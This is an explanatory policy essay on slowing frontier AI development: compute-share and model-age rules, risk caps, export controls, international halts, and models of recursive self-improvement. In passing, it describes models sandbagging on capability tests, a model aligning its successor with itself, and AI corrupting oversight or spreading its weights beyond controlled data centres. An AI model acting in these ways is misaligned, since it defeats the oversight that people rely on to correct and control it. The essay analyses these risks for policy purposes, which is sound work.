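
The AI Futures Project thinks that fixed compute shares add the most time when extra time is least useful. For example, suppose a takeoff has four stages that need equal amounts of research, and each stage ends with a model that works faster than the last. At full speed, the stages take 10, 5, 2 and 1 months. Suppose also that the compute shares make every stage four times as long, which is roughly what the earlier formula for compute cuts gives if capability research falls from 64% to 10% of a company's compute.

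| Stage | Full speed (months) | Fixed compute shares (months) | Nine-month age rule (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Total | 18 | 72 | 28.9 |

The shares add 54 months, but 30 of them fall in the first stage and only three in the last. Multiplying every stage by the same number adds the most time to the longest stages, which come first in an accelerating takeoff. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, for much the same reasons as Calero.

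The age rule adds only 11 months, but it makes the last stage slightly longer than the shares do. It has no effect in the first stage, because the company already has a model old enough to use. By the fourth stage, the company has to use models one or two generations behind for research that the newest model could finish in one month. In the same example, a 90-day wait would add 4.3 months and a 14-day wait about three weeks, similar to Lifland's estimates for the automation of white-collar work.

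The age rule also slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the models doing it, and that this ability doubles every D months without a rule. With a wait of L months, the doubling time becomes D′, where

D′ = D × 2^(L / D′)

The last factor is how far the permitted models lag behind the newest ones. It contains D′ because the rule also slows the arrival of new models, which reduces the gap. The next table shows how many times longer each doubling takes.

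| Doubling time without a rule | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

A nine-month-old model is still fairly up to date if ability doubles once a year, but badly out of date if ability doubles every month. This could make the rule easier to agree on, because someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development should expect the rule to change little. The effect would be smaller than in the table if people still did much of the work, or if a shortage of compute limited progress more than the quality of the AI systems doing the research.

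The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier capability and adjust the compute shares as it rises, instead of keeping them fixed. If the shares in the example only doubled the length of the first two stages but made the last two eight times as long, the whole takeoff would take 54 months instead of 72, but the last two stages would take 24 months instead of 12. Someone would have to notice each stage and tighten the rule in time, though, and companies could train models to do badly on the tests that trigger each change. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

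More time early on may also help, because a company that can't yet protect its models from theft could improve its security before it has very capable ones.

### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth design limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely a company is to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates. The company would make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its operations keep risk below the limit.

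A company could meet the limit by going slower or by making its work safer. It might use an AI design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor with itself. The other rules don't reward such choices. If the assessors judge risk correctly, progress is slowest when risk is highest, which is probably late in takeoff. If they find a new system safe, the company can move on and use it for safety research.

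As an example, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It thinks a risk cap could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and says that for three companies this means about 1% a month each. If the risks are independent, the total after *n* months is

total risk = 1 − 0.99^(3n)

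This comes to 40% after 17 months, so the arithmetic is right. But the full-speed takeoff also lasts about 17 months, so the entire improvement comes from making each month safer. The full-speed case works out at about 2.5% a month for each company.

If the cap also slowed the takeoff, 1% a month would no longer be strict enough. Total risk would reach 60% over 30 months and return to 75% after 46. Keeping it to 40% over 30 months would require an average of about 0.57% a month. A regulator therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, because a slower takeoff could otherwise spread the same danger over more months. The AI Futures Project notes that early months may be safer than average, which would leave room for a higher limit later.

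Even a 1% risk per month is enormous by ordinary standards. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. It is also doubtful that anyone could measure the risk. METR's existing reviews of AI companies don't include the numerical estimates that a cap would need. For now, Lifland prefers limits on research compute over rules that block a model until its safety catches up with its capability.

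### Publishing how companies use their compute

Auditors can start checking compute before there is any cap. Larsen and Dean propose that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute, with an independent auditor verifying the figures. The process has three steps:

- The company logs every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours it took, who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.
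- It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human checks. Any job that advances capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company estimates idle compute separately, including spare chips and new machines not yet in use.
- It publishes the totals.

In the example where the company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, it uses 19% to serve customers and 4% to check for misuse, and 7% is idle. The disclosure would also show how much of the customer share feeds back into training, which is 2% in the example.

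The figures would be useful even without a legal limit. A company that claims to be slowing down could use them to prove it, and rivals that also slowed down would have less reason to fear they were doing so alone. If a law came later, companies and auditors would already have tested the accounting, which would shorten the response lag. Enforcing other restrictions also requires these figures, because otherwise a company could obey a safety rule on most of its chips and break it on a few that nobody was counting.

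### Where the safety compute comes from

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capability research and give much of it to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that taking compute from customers for safety research might work almost as well as taking it from capability research. In Gan's model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe during takeoff but cannot reduce services to customers by more than a fixed amount. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the time spent at each dangerous level and makes customers wait longer for better AI.

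With Gan's standard settings, shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research.

This is a serious challenge to proposals that slow capability research while increasing services to customers. But it depends on the limit on lost services, and a regulator willing to accept a larger loss could slow research much more. The value of doing so depends on how quickly safety knowledge grows with time and compute, which is uncertain. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows which safety methods work loses little, unless safety research also advances capability.

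### Objections to the rules

That exception matters because the two kinds of research are hard to separate. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to be a mixture, and companies know much more about them than a regulator does. Instead of trying to separate the two kinds precisely, it would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the full cost and give its competitors the results.

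Publication also has a drawback because companies won't test their most valuable code if the results would reveal it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research. Auditors could approve some secrecy, and the share would rise towards 25% once the arrangement worked. Larsen and Dean's stricter definition closes the same loophole, but under a cap it would also restrict safety research that happens to make models more capable.

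Another worry is that companies will put pressure on the auditors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November outline partly meets this objection by letting the government block both releases and internal training. Penalties don't protect the auditors' judgement, though. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would try to persuade auditors that their systems were safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that resists this. Compute figures leave less room for persuasion, which is a reason to start with them.

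A government could also abuse its power to stop a company. Risk assessments are especially easy to abuse, because an official could punish a disliked company with a biased judgement and nobody could prove the bias. Rules on compute shares apply to every company equally, and it is easier to show that someone ignored a violation. Amodei wants a clearly defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable at present, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

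A weak federal law could cause the opposite problem by blocking stricter rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports Amodei's statements that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability for harm.

Finally, slowing AI delays its benefits. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that they might never arrive, because progress depends on investors' enthusiasm and a pause would probably end the investment boom, leaving only slow improvements in hardware. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to stop for an extremely long time if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also suggests that fear of losing the benefits forever is a poor reason to remain in immediate danger.

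Wolajacy's argument applies mainly to a long halt that frightens investors. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies could earn more from the models they already have, since the customers' share rises from 19% to 51% in their example. People would lose less from the delay because they would get more of today's AI while waiting for better systems. But they would still go without whatever only those better systems could provide, such as cures that current models can't find.

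### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In August, its members' median dates for reaching that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought strict pacing would already be clearly beneficial, while others thought starting before the milestone would make little difference or help slightly.

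In their modelling, starting sooner mostly adds time before takeoff, as do the early compute cuts described earlier. But a government that plans to wait may never act, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the milestone when AI passes a more dangerous one.

Members of the AI Futures Project agree on starting moderate pilots now. They especially recommend a published safety share of 5% to 20%, because it would help immediately and the publication rules need to be tried out. Governments could also choose auditors now and decide what access they will have. These preparations would barely slow frontier development, and they would let a government impose stricter limits more quickly.

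## How rivals and cheaper AI change the best timing

A company or country that slows down alone can do so only until a rival catches up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long that would take. If the United States paused alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

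### Spending a lead

A lead limits how much delay the leader can afford, but the leader can choose when to take it. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed. It can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, and in both cases it gives up six months of progress before the rival draws level. If the leader works at a fraction *v* of its normal speed, a lead of *L* months lasts

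L / (1 − v) months

If a month of preparation is worth most just before AI becomes dangerous, the leader should save its lead for that point. It might even speed up first. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival and, at normal speed, 12 months from the dangerous level. If it kept to that speed, it would get there in 12 months and could then stop for six before the rival caught up. If it worked twice as fast as the rival, it would get there in six months and could stop for 12. Both plans take 18 months in total. Speeding up fails if the rival also speeds up, if someone steals the leader's model, or if the leader reaches the dangerous level and doesn't stop.

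Amodei relies mainly on action within the United States. He also wants to coordinate with China, but would keep export controls on chips while doing so. He welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed with China in September. He hopes to gain only an extra year or two. His company, Anthropic, has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping evasion of the export controls and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The current lead is probably smaller. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put it at "several months or more". And if American companies used a whole 12-month lead for safety, their Chinese rivals would catch up with them.

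Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland expects preparation to take longer than any American lead would last, so he wants an agreement with China. If talks fail, his "Plan B" includes trying to slow China down.

A lead of 12 to 24 months could allow a year of preparation. Giving up that lead in a failed attempt to negotiate an agreement would be a serious loss if a year is enough, but a much smaller one if preparation takes ten years, because the lead would be too short anyway.

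### Slowing the followers

When a leader slows down, developers who copy it may slow down too. Suppose a follower is six months behind and half of its progress comes from copying the leader's models and methods. If the leader stops, the follower can still copy what already exists, so it catches up in six months. After that it has nobody to copy and moves at half speed. If the dangerous level is a year of normal progress beyond the leader's current models, the follower reaches it after 30 months instead of 18.

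The leader's pause therefore gives everyone more time, but it doesn't make the lead last longer unless the leader also hides its best models. The figure of one-half is invented, and the effect would be small for a follower with strong research of its own.

The US government is trying to slow the followers directly. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the gap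 between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

If that meant every Chinese developer progressed at half speed, a six-month American lead would last through a 12-month pause. That estimate is probably too optimistic. Releases that come half as often may each be a bigger step, Moonshot is only one company, and many chips get past the controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into China.

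Export controls also affect the chance of an agreement. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) says China might accept joint limits partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By that reasoning, a larger American lead makes a deal more attractive to China but less attractive to the United States, which would have more to give up.

### When developers choose to be careful

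A developer with a lead may still choose not to use it to improve safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses game theory to study how this choice depends on the length of the race.

In their basic model, two developers work through *W* steps towards a large prize *B*. Each step also brings a small benefit *b*, such as income from products. A careful developer pays a safety cost at every step. A reckless one avoids this cost and works *s* times as fast, but it has a probability *p* of an accident that wipes out its gains. It may also be caught at any step and earn nothing for that step. A third type starts careful and then copies its opponent's last move. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to imitate whoever is doing best.

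If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two careful developers share it. Two reckless ones share it too, and get it *s* times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Caution is therefore better for the developers as a group when

p > 1 − 1/s

But a reckless developer racing against a careful one wins the whole prize. This temptation means that caution spreads through the population only when

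p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If reckless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, all developers would do better if everyone were careful, but the reckless ones keep winning and the others imitate them, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Below 33%, caution is a waste of time in the model.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and the risk of getting caught deters recklessness. The table compares the two cases. The long-race figures apply Han and colleagues' payoff formulas to their example values, with a safety cost of 1 and a benefit of 4 per step, and a 50% chance of catching a reckless developer at each step.

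| | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above which caution is best for the developers as a group | 33% | 33% |
| Risk above which caution spreads | 78% | 0% |

When the prize is far away, developers are careful even if the risk is low, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage risk-taking. They also find that a regulator needs to know only whether someone could win soon, not exactly when. If distance from the prize has the same effect within a single race, companies that behave well today may start cutting corners once the prize looks close. A government would then want binding rules ready before that point, even if the rules changed little at first.

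In the model, an accident harms only the reckless developer or, in an extended version, the others in the race, but a real loss of control would also harm billions of people who had no share in the prize. Counting their losses would greatly lower the 33% threshold. The 78% threshold would not change, because it depends only on the developers' own gains and losses. Regulation would then be useful over a much wider range of risks, and the advice to encourage risk-taking would rarely apply. Adding more developers to a short race widens the range further, because it becomes more likely that at least one is reckless.

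### How fast a fixed limit erodes

Limits on computing power get weaker as AI gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this as a chain:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts those operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

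Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. More people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore still reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A regulator can begin by watching a few companies, but it has to prepare for many others to reach the same capabilities later.

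How soon that day comes depends on the difference in budgets:

delay in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given capability threefold each year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of training such a model by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could train an equally capable model about 1.6 years later, and one with a hundredth of the budget about 3.2 years later.

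Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates an even faster fall, of about 13-fold a year, in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. On one PhD-level science test, the cost per question of scoring 75% fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent. These are the costs of using AI, not of training it, so they apply to a different kind of limit.

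| What the limit fixes | What weakens it | Erosion in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | Better algorithms | 9-fold |
| Spending on training | Better algorithms and cheaper chips | 18-fold |
| Spending on the use of AI at a given level of ability | Everything that makes AI cheaper to use | 169-fold |

The last row matters most once AI does the research. If the trend continued, a group that can afford ten AI researchers of a given ability today could afford nearly 1,700 of them in two years, provided it could get access to the models.

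A halt at the frontier makes this worse in one way, because it lets smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that this happens when performance reaches a ceiling, since the leaders can't improve further. A halt deliberately imposes such a ceiling. Each year it lasts, more developers come close to the limit, and inspectors have more of them to watch.

Improving algorithms could quickly make the chip limit in MIRI's proposal unworkable. The proposal would allow people to keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, keeping the same limit on capability would mean lowering the chip limit to fewer than two after two years, and to a fifth of one chip after four. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally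 undesirable.

They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Progress may also be uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, or about two years of average progress at once. Another such discovery might come with little warning.

Carlsmith thinks algorithms are much harder to restrain than chips because the research behind them is harder to monitor or prevent. Any computing power outside an agreement's control becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments could track them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Cutting the computing power available for experiments would also slow algorithmic progress,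 so the threefold rate probably overstates progress under a strict halt.

### A halt or a shared climb

MIRI's agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit on unmonitored chips would help enforce the training ban, because 16 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about two years to reach 10^24. An executive council, initially of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and military strikes on AI facilities would be a last resort. The halt would continue until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which might take decades.

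Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, chips are spreading, and governments may start building secret data centres. Their most specific deadline for the halt is before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI development. Once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more invasive. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this deadline may already have passed. If it has, a new version of the agreement would need rules on the use of existing models.

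The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different agreement, Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In Alexander's account, they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and have it work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres.

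| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When it must start | Before AI can substantially automate AI development | 2029 in the scenario, a year before superintelligence would have arrived |
| What it needs first | Known chip locations, inspectors inside data centres, a definition of banned research | Known chip locations, and monitoring technology that takes one or two years to build |
| What happens to capability | It stays below a fixed limit | It rises in agreed steps |
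| How long it lasts | As long as necessary, possibly decades | About 11 years |

Engineers would have to start on the monitoring technology by 2027 or 2028 for a deal to begin in 2029. But if Todd is right that AI could come close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, the most dangerous period might be over before the deal began. The AI Futures Project needed a date for its story, but it would like something like Plan A to start soon because it doesn't know how much time is left.

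Both agreements depend on finding the chips. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved threefold a year, the hidden 1.5% could do as much after 3.8 years as all the world's AI chips can do today. That would take ten years if algorithms improved by about 50% a year.

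Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it also makes all AI research public, so a secret project could use every published improvement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that openly sharing ideas drives the field, and wanted to make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge. Another asked how such a ban would help if both governments still knew the secrets, since each could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing. Publication at least lets outsiders see what is happening and check the safety arguments. A third commenter preferred strict limits on the supply of chips, and thought that these alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

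*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* instead argues that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. This matters more for Plan A than for a halt, because Plan A's members would have to agree on every step upwards, while the members of MIRI's agreement would have to make such decisions mainly at the end. One AI Futures Project author, replying to comments, said that a long shutdown like MIRI's, which the scenario includes as "Plan S", might be better than Plan A.

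Actual diplomacy is much further behind. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on capability. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to their halt that starts with joint declarations and limited information sharing, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and only then reaches tested inspections and binding limits. The compact would belong near the start of that path.

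### The case against early restraint

The most common objection to a pause is that careful developers would slow down and less careful ones would overtake them. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, which a pause would reduce to 25%, and the closest rival's AI carries a 50% risk. If the leader would otherwise be certain to win, pausing lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of winning stays below 20%. If the pause came when researchers could learn more, and so cut the leader's risk to 20%, the rival's chance could be as high as 33% before pausing raised the overall risk. A short pause long before AI becomes dangerous can therefore do harm even if safety researchers use the time well.

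Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. He worries about giving ground to authoritarian governments and about international agreements that concentrate power by centralising AI development. A badly planned restriction could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. On the concentration of power, MIRI replies that the present course is worse, since a private company might build an obedient superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it.

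Restraint that begins early also has to last longer, which gives it more time to collapse. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia survived for decades before the last one expired in 2026. If an AI agreement collapsed after ten years, followers would have caught up with the leaders, and everyone would have better chips and algorithms. By Han and colleagues' reasoning, developers are least likely to be careful in this kind of race, with more competitors and a nearer prize. Plan A therefore aims to go as fast as safety allows, to finish the work before the agreement fails.

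Scher and colleagues try to make their agreement harder to leave by requiring a departing country to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early than find that a short one wasn't enough.

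These objections are weaker against preparations that don't slow anyone down. Carlsmith makes a strong case for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to restrain AI development if the evidence shows that it is necessary. Locating chips, developing ways to inspect data centres and setting up hotlines between governments wouldn't give anyone the lead. This work also gets harder with delay, because every year there are more chips to find and fewer of them are enough to be dangerous.

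## Whether intervention can still work after recursive self-improvement begins

A government that has built the means to restrain AI may not use them until AI systems have taken over much of the research on their successors. Some people argue that nothing would work by then. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the process has become self-sustaining, because AI can speed up its own development for years without reaching that point.

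### The point at which the loop sustains itself

Suppose a company finds a better training method, which puts its AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better AI then speeds up the search for the next improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether the extra lead grows or shrinks as it passes from one generation to the next. The answer depends on a reproduction number, like the one for an infection:

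R = χ × a / σ

- a is the gain, or how much a small increase in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly research productivity falls as the easier discoveries run out.

If R is above 1, the lead grows and the loop sustains itself, while below 1 the lead fades. R is much like the r used in the debate about software progress on fixed hardware, but it also accounts for improvements that don't make it into the next model.

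In the simplest case, each development cycle multiplies the lead by R. After five cycles, a lead of 1 unit shrinks to 0.33 if R is 0.8 and grows to 3.1 if R is 1.25.

More compute, money or staff doesn't change R in this model. Faster research produces more feedback, but it also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the two effects cancel. A company that buys more chips can therefore progress very quickly while still below the threshold, and another company can pass the threshold while progressing slowly. Compute can still affect R indirectly, for example if extra experiments let a company test and adopt more of its AI's ideas.

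The length of a development cycle, τ, doesn't change R either, but it limits how fast the lead can grow. If v is the pace of research, the lead grows at a rate λ that satisfies

λ + vσ = vσ × R × e^(−λτ)

The table solves this for R = 1.25 and a six-month cycle.

| Pace of research (vσ, per year) | Time for the lead to double |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 years |
| 1 | 4.4 years |
| 10 | 1.9 years |
| Unlimited | 1.6 years |

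Even with unlimited resources, the doubling time can't fall below 1.6 years, because an improvement doesn't affect research until the next system is ready. The top row shows how slowly a self-sustaining loop can start.

In the same equation, a late intervention that cuts the pace of research tenfold, from 10 to 1, more than doubles the doubling time but leaves R above 1. Making developers wait before using new models for research has a similar effect because it lengthens the cycle. To bring R back below 1, a regulator would have to reduce the share of the AI's work that reaches its successor. It would have to block slightly more than a fifth of that work if R is 1.25, and more than four fifths if R is 5.

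### Above the threshold without an explosion

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, assuming that AGI lies halfway between today's AI and the limit of current methods, and superintelligence four fifths of the way. In the simulations, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit. The highest value of R in each row follows from Burtsev's formula.

| Gain (a) | Highest R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
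|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys whose timelines now look slow, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ. The differences between the rows are more informative. With a gain of 3, the loop passes the threshold, falls back below it before AGI arrives, and leaves almost 12 years before superintelligence. With a gain of 15, that interval is about five months, and "after recursive self-improvement begins" could describe either case.

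A self-improvement loop that has faded can also restart if a new design makes more discoveries easy to reach. Conversely, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't show that the acceleration will last.

Companies can pass the threshold of R = 1 together even if none has passed it alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. Their combined R is 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios, a group of companies that shared improvements freely put a fifth less effort into research than secretive companies, but went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. This is a problem for Plan A, because making all AI research public could push the combined R above 1.

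### When limits rule out a runaway

In mathematical models, a runaway means that capability becomes infinite by some finite date. Nobody expects that literally, but it marks growth that would outpace any response. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive conditions for it from a simple rule:

growth in capability = c × capability^p

In a simple model, capability grows at a rate equal to c times capability to the power p. If p is above 1 and c doesn't shrink, there is a runaway, meaning that capability grows without limit in a finite time. This can't happen if p is 1 or less and c stays bounded. For example, with a starting capability of 1, c at 1 per year and p = 1.5, capability reaches 4 after one year and 16 after eighteen months, and grows without limit as the second year ends. With p = 1, it reaches only 7.4 after two years.

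A limit on resources can prevent the runaway even when p is above 1. If the power supply keeps capability from rising by more than 10 units a year, growth with p = 1.5 reaches that limit after about 13 months, and capability is about 14 at the end of the second year. Jafari and colleagues propose that operators calculate such limits from their power, cooling and memory bandwidth, and enforce lower limits with power caps and safety tests.

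A ceiling on electricity, like a freeze on compute, still allows algorithms to improve, so the limit has to apply to improvement as a whole. Preventing a runaway also doesn't make AI safe, because a capability of 14 could be far above the dangerous level.

Time can also be the limiting resource. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a runaway requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a month, only four fit. A legal minimum of three months per generation would reduce the number to three.

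Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. In one such case, capability starts at 2 and reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Proof that capability will never become infinite would therefore offer little reassurance.

### The argument that intervention comes too late

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest claim about late intervention. They define an "intelligence recursion" as AI research and development done without people, for example by 10,000 copies of an AI that each work at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. If people start such a recursion at full speed, they write, "losing control is highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards.

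Some argue that controlling recursive self-improvement requires controlling its first step, and that current safeguards are unreliable. Developers can't rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they want to avoid. If they fail to control the process, they may be unable to return to a safer system.

The full argument that intervention would then come too late has four premises:

1. AI capability grows faster than people can respond.
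2. AI systems can by then corrupt the oversight that people rely on.
3. The systems, or copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), can spread beyond the data centres that people control.
4. The people in charge won't stop.

Speed alone doesn't make intervention impossible. People can cut the power to a fast system as easily as to a slow one, provided they still control the building and decide to act. The argument therefore also depends on at least one of the other premises.

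### Whether growth outruns the response

The seven-month response in the earlier example of an incident report and review would come too late in Burtsev's fastest scenario, where superintelligence follows AGI in about five months. In the next fastest scenario, the same response would be complete about two years before superintelligence. A response would therefore come too late only if the feedback from self-improvement were very strong or the response very slow, and governments can respond faster by deciding in advance what to do.

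AI still needs chips and electricity. In one set of examples, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the effective compute of AGI. Hardware never limits AI progress if data centres can supply eight times what AGI needs at the time AGI arrives, and keep growing, but a shortage delays superintelligence if they can supply only twice as much.

A self-improvement loop may be slow at first, but it is also hard to recognise because early progress above the threshold looks like ordinary progress. Officials may therefore not realise that their time to respond is already limited. Burtsev suggests measuring whether each gain in research ability contributes more to the next gain than the previous one did. That would take several development cycles, and a fast loop might not leave enough time for them.

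The gap between what AI can do and what people can control may widen without immediate danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that safeguards can keep an adequate safety margin while the gap grows, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Fast growth is a reason to check the margin often, but it doesn't prove the margin is gone.

### Whether AI would hold back

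The law professor Peter Salib doubts that capable AI would choose to improve itself at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI with its own goals would face the same problem with its successor that people face with AI. The successor might have different goals and disable the original. (Salib writes of AI fearing this, but the argument needs only systems that behave as if they did.)

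Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't solve the problem, because AI systems often learn something other than what their training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. When they then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

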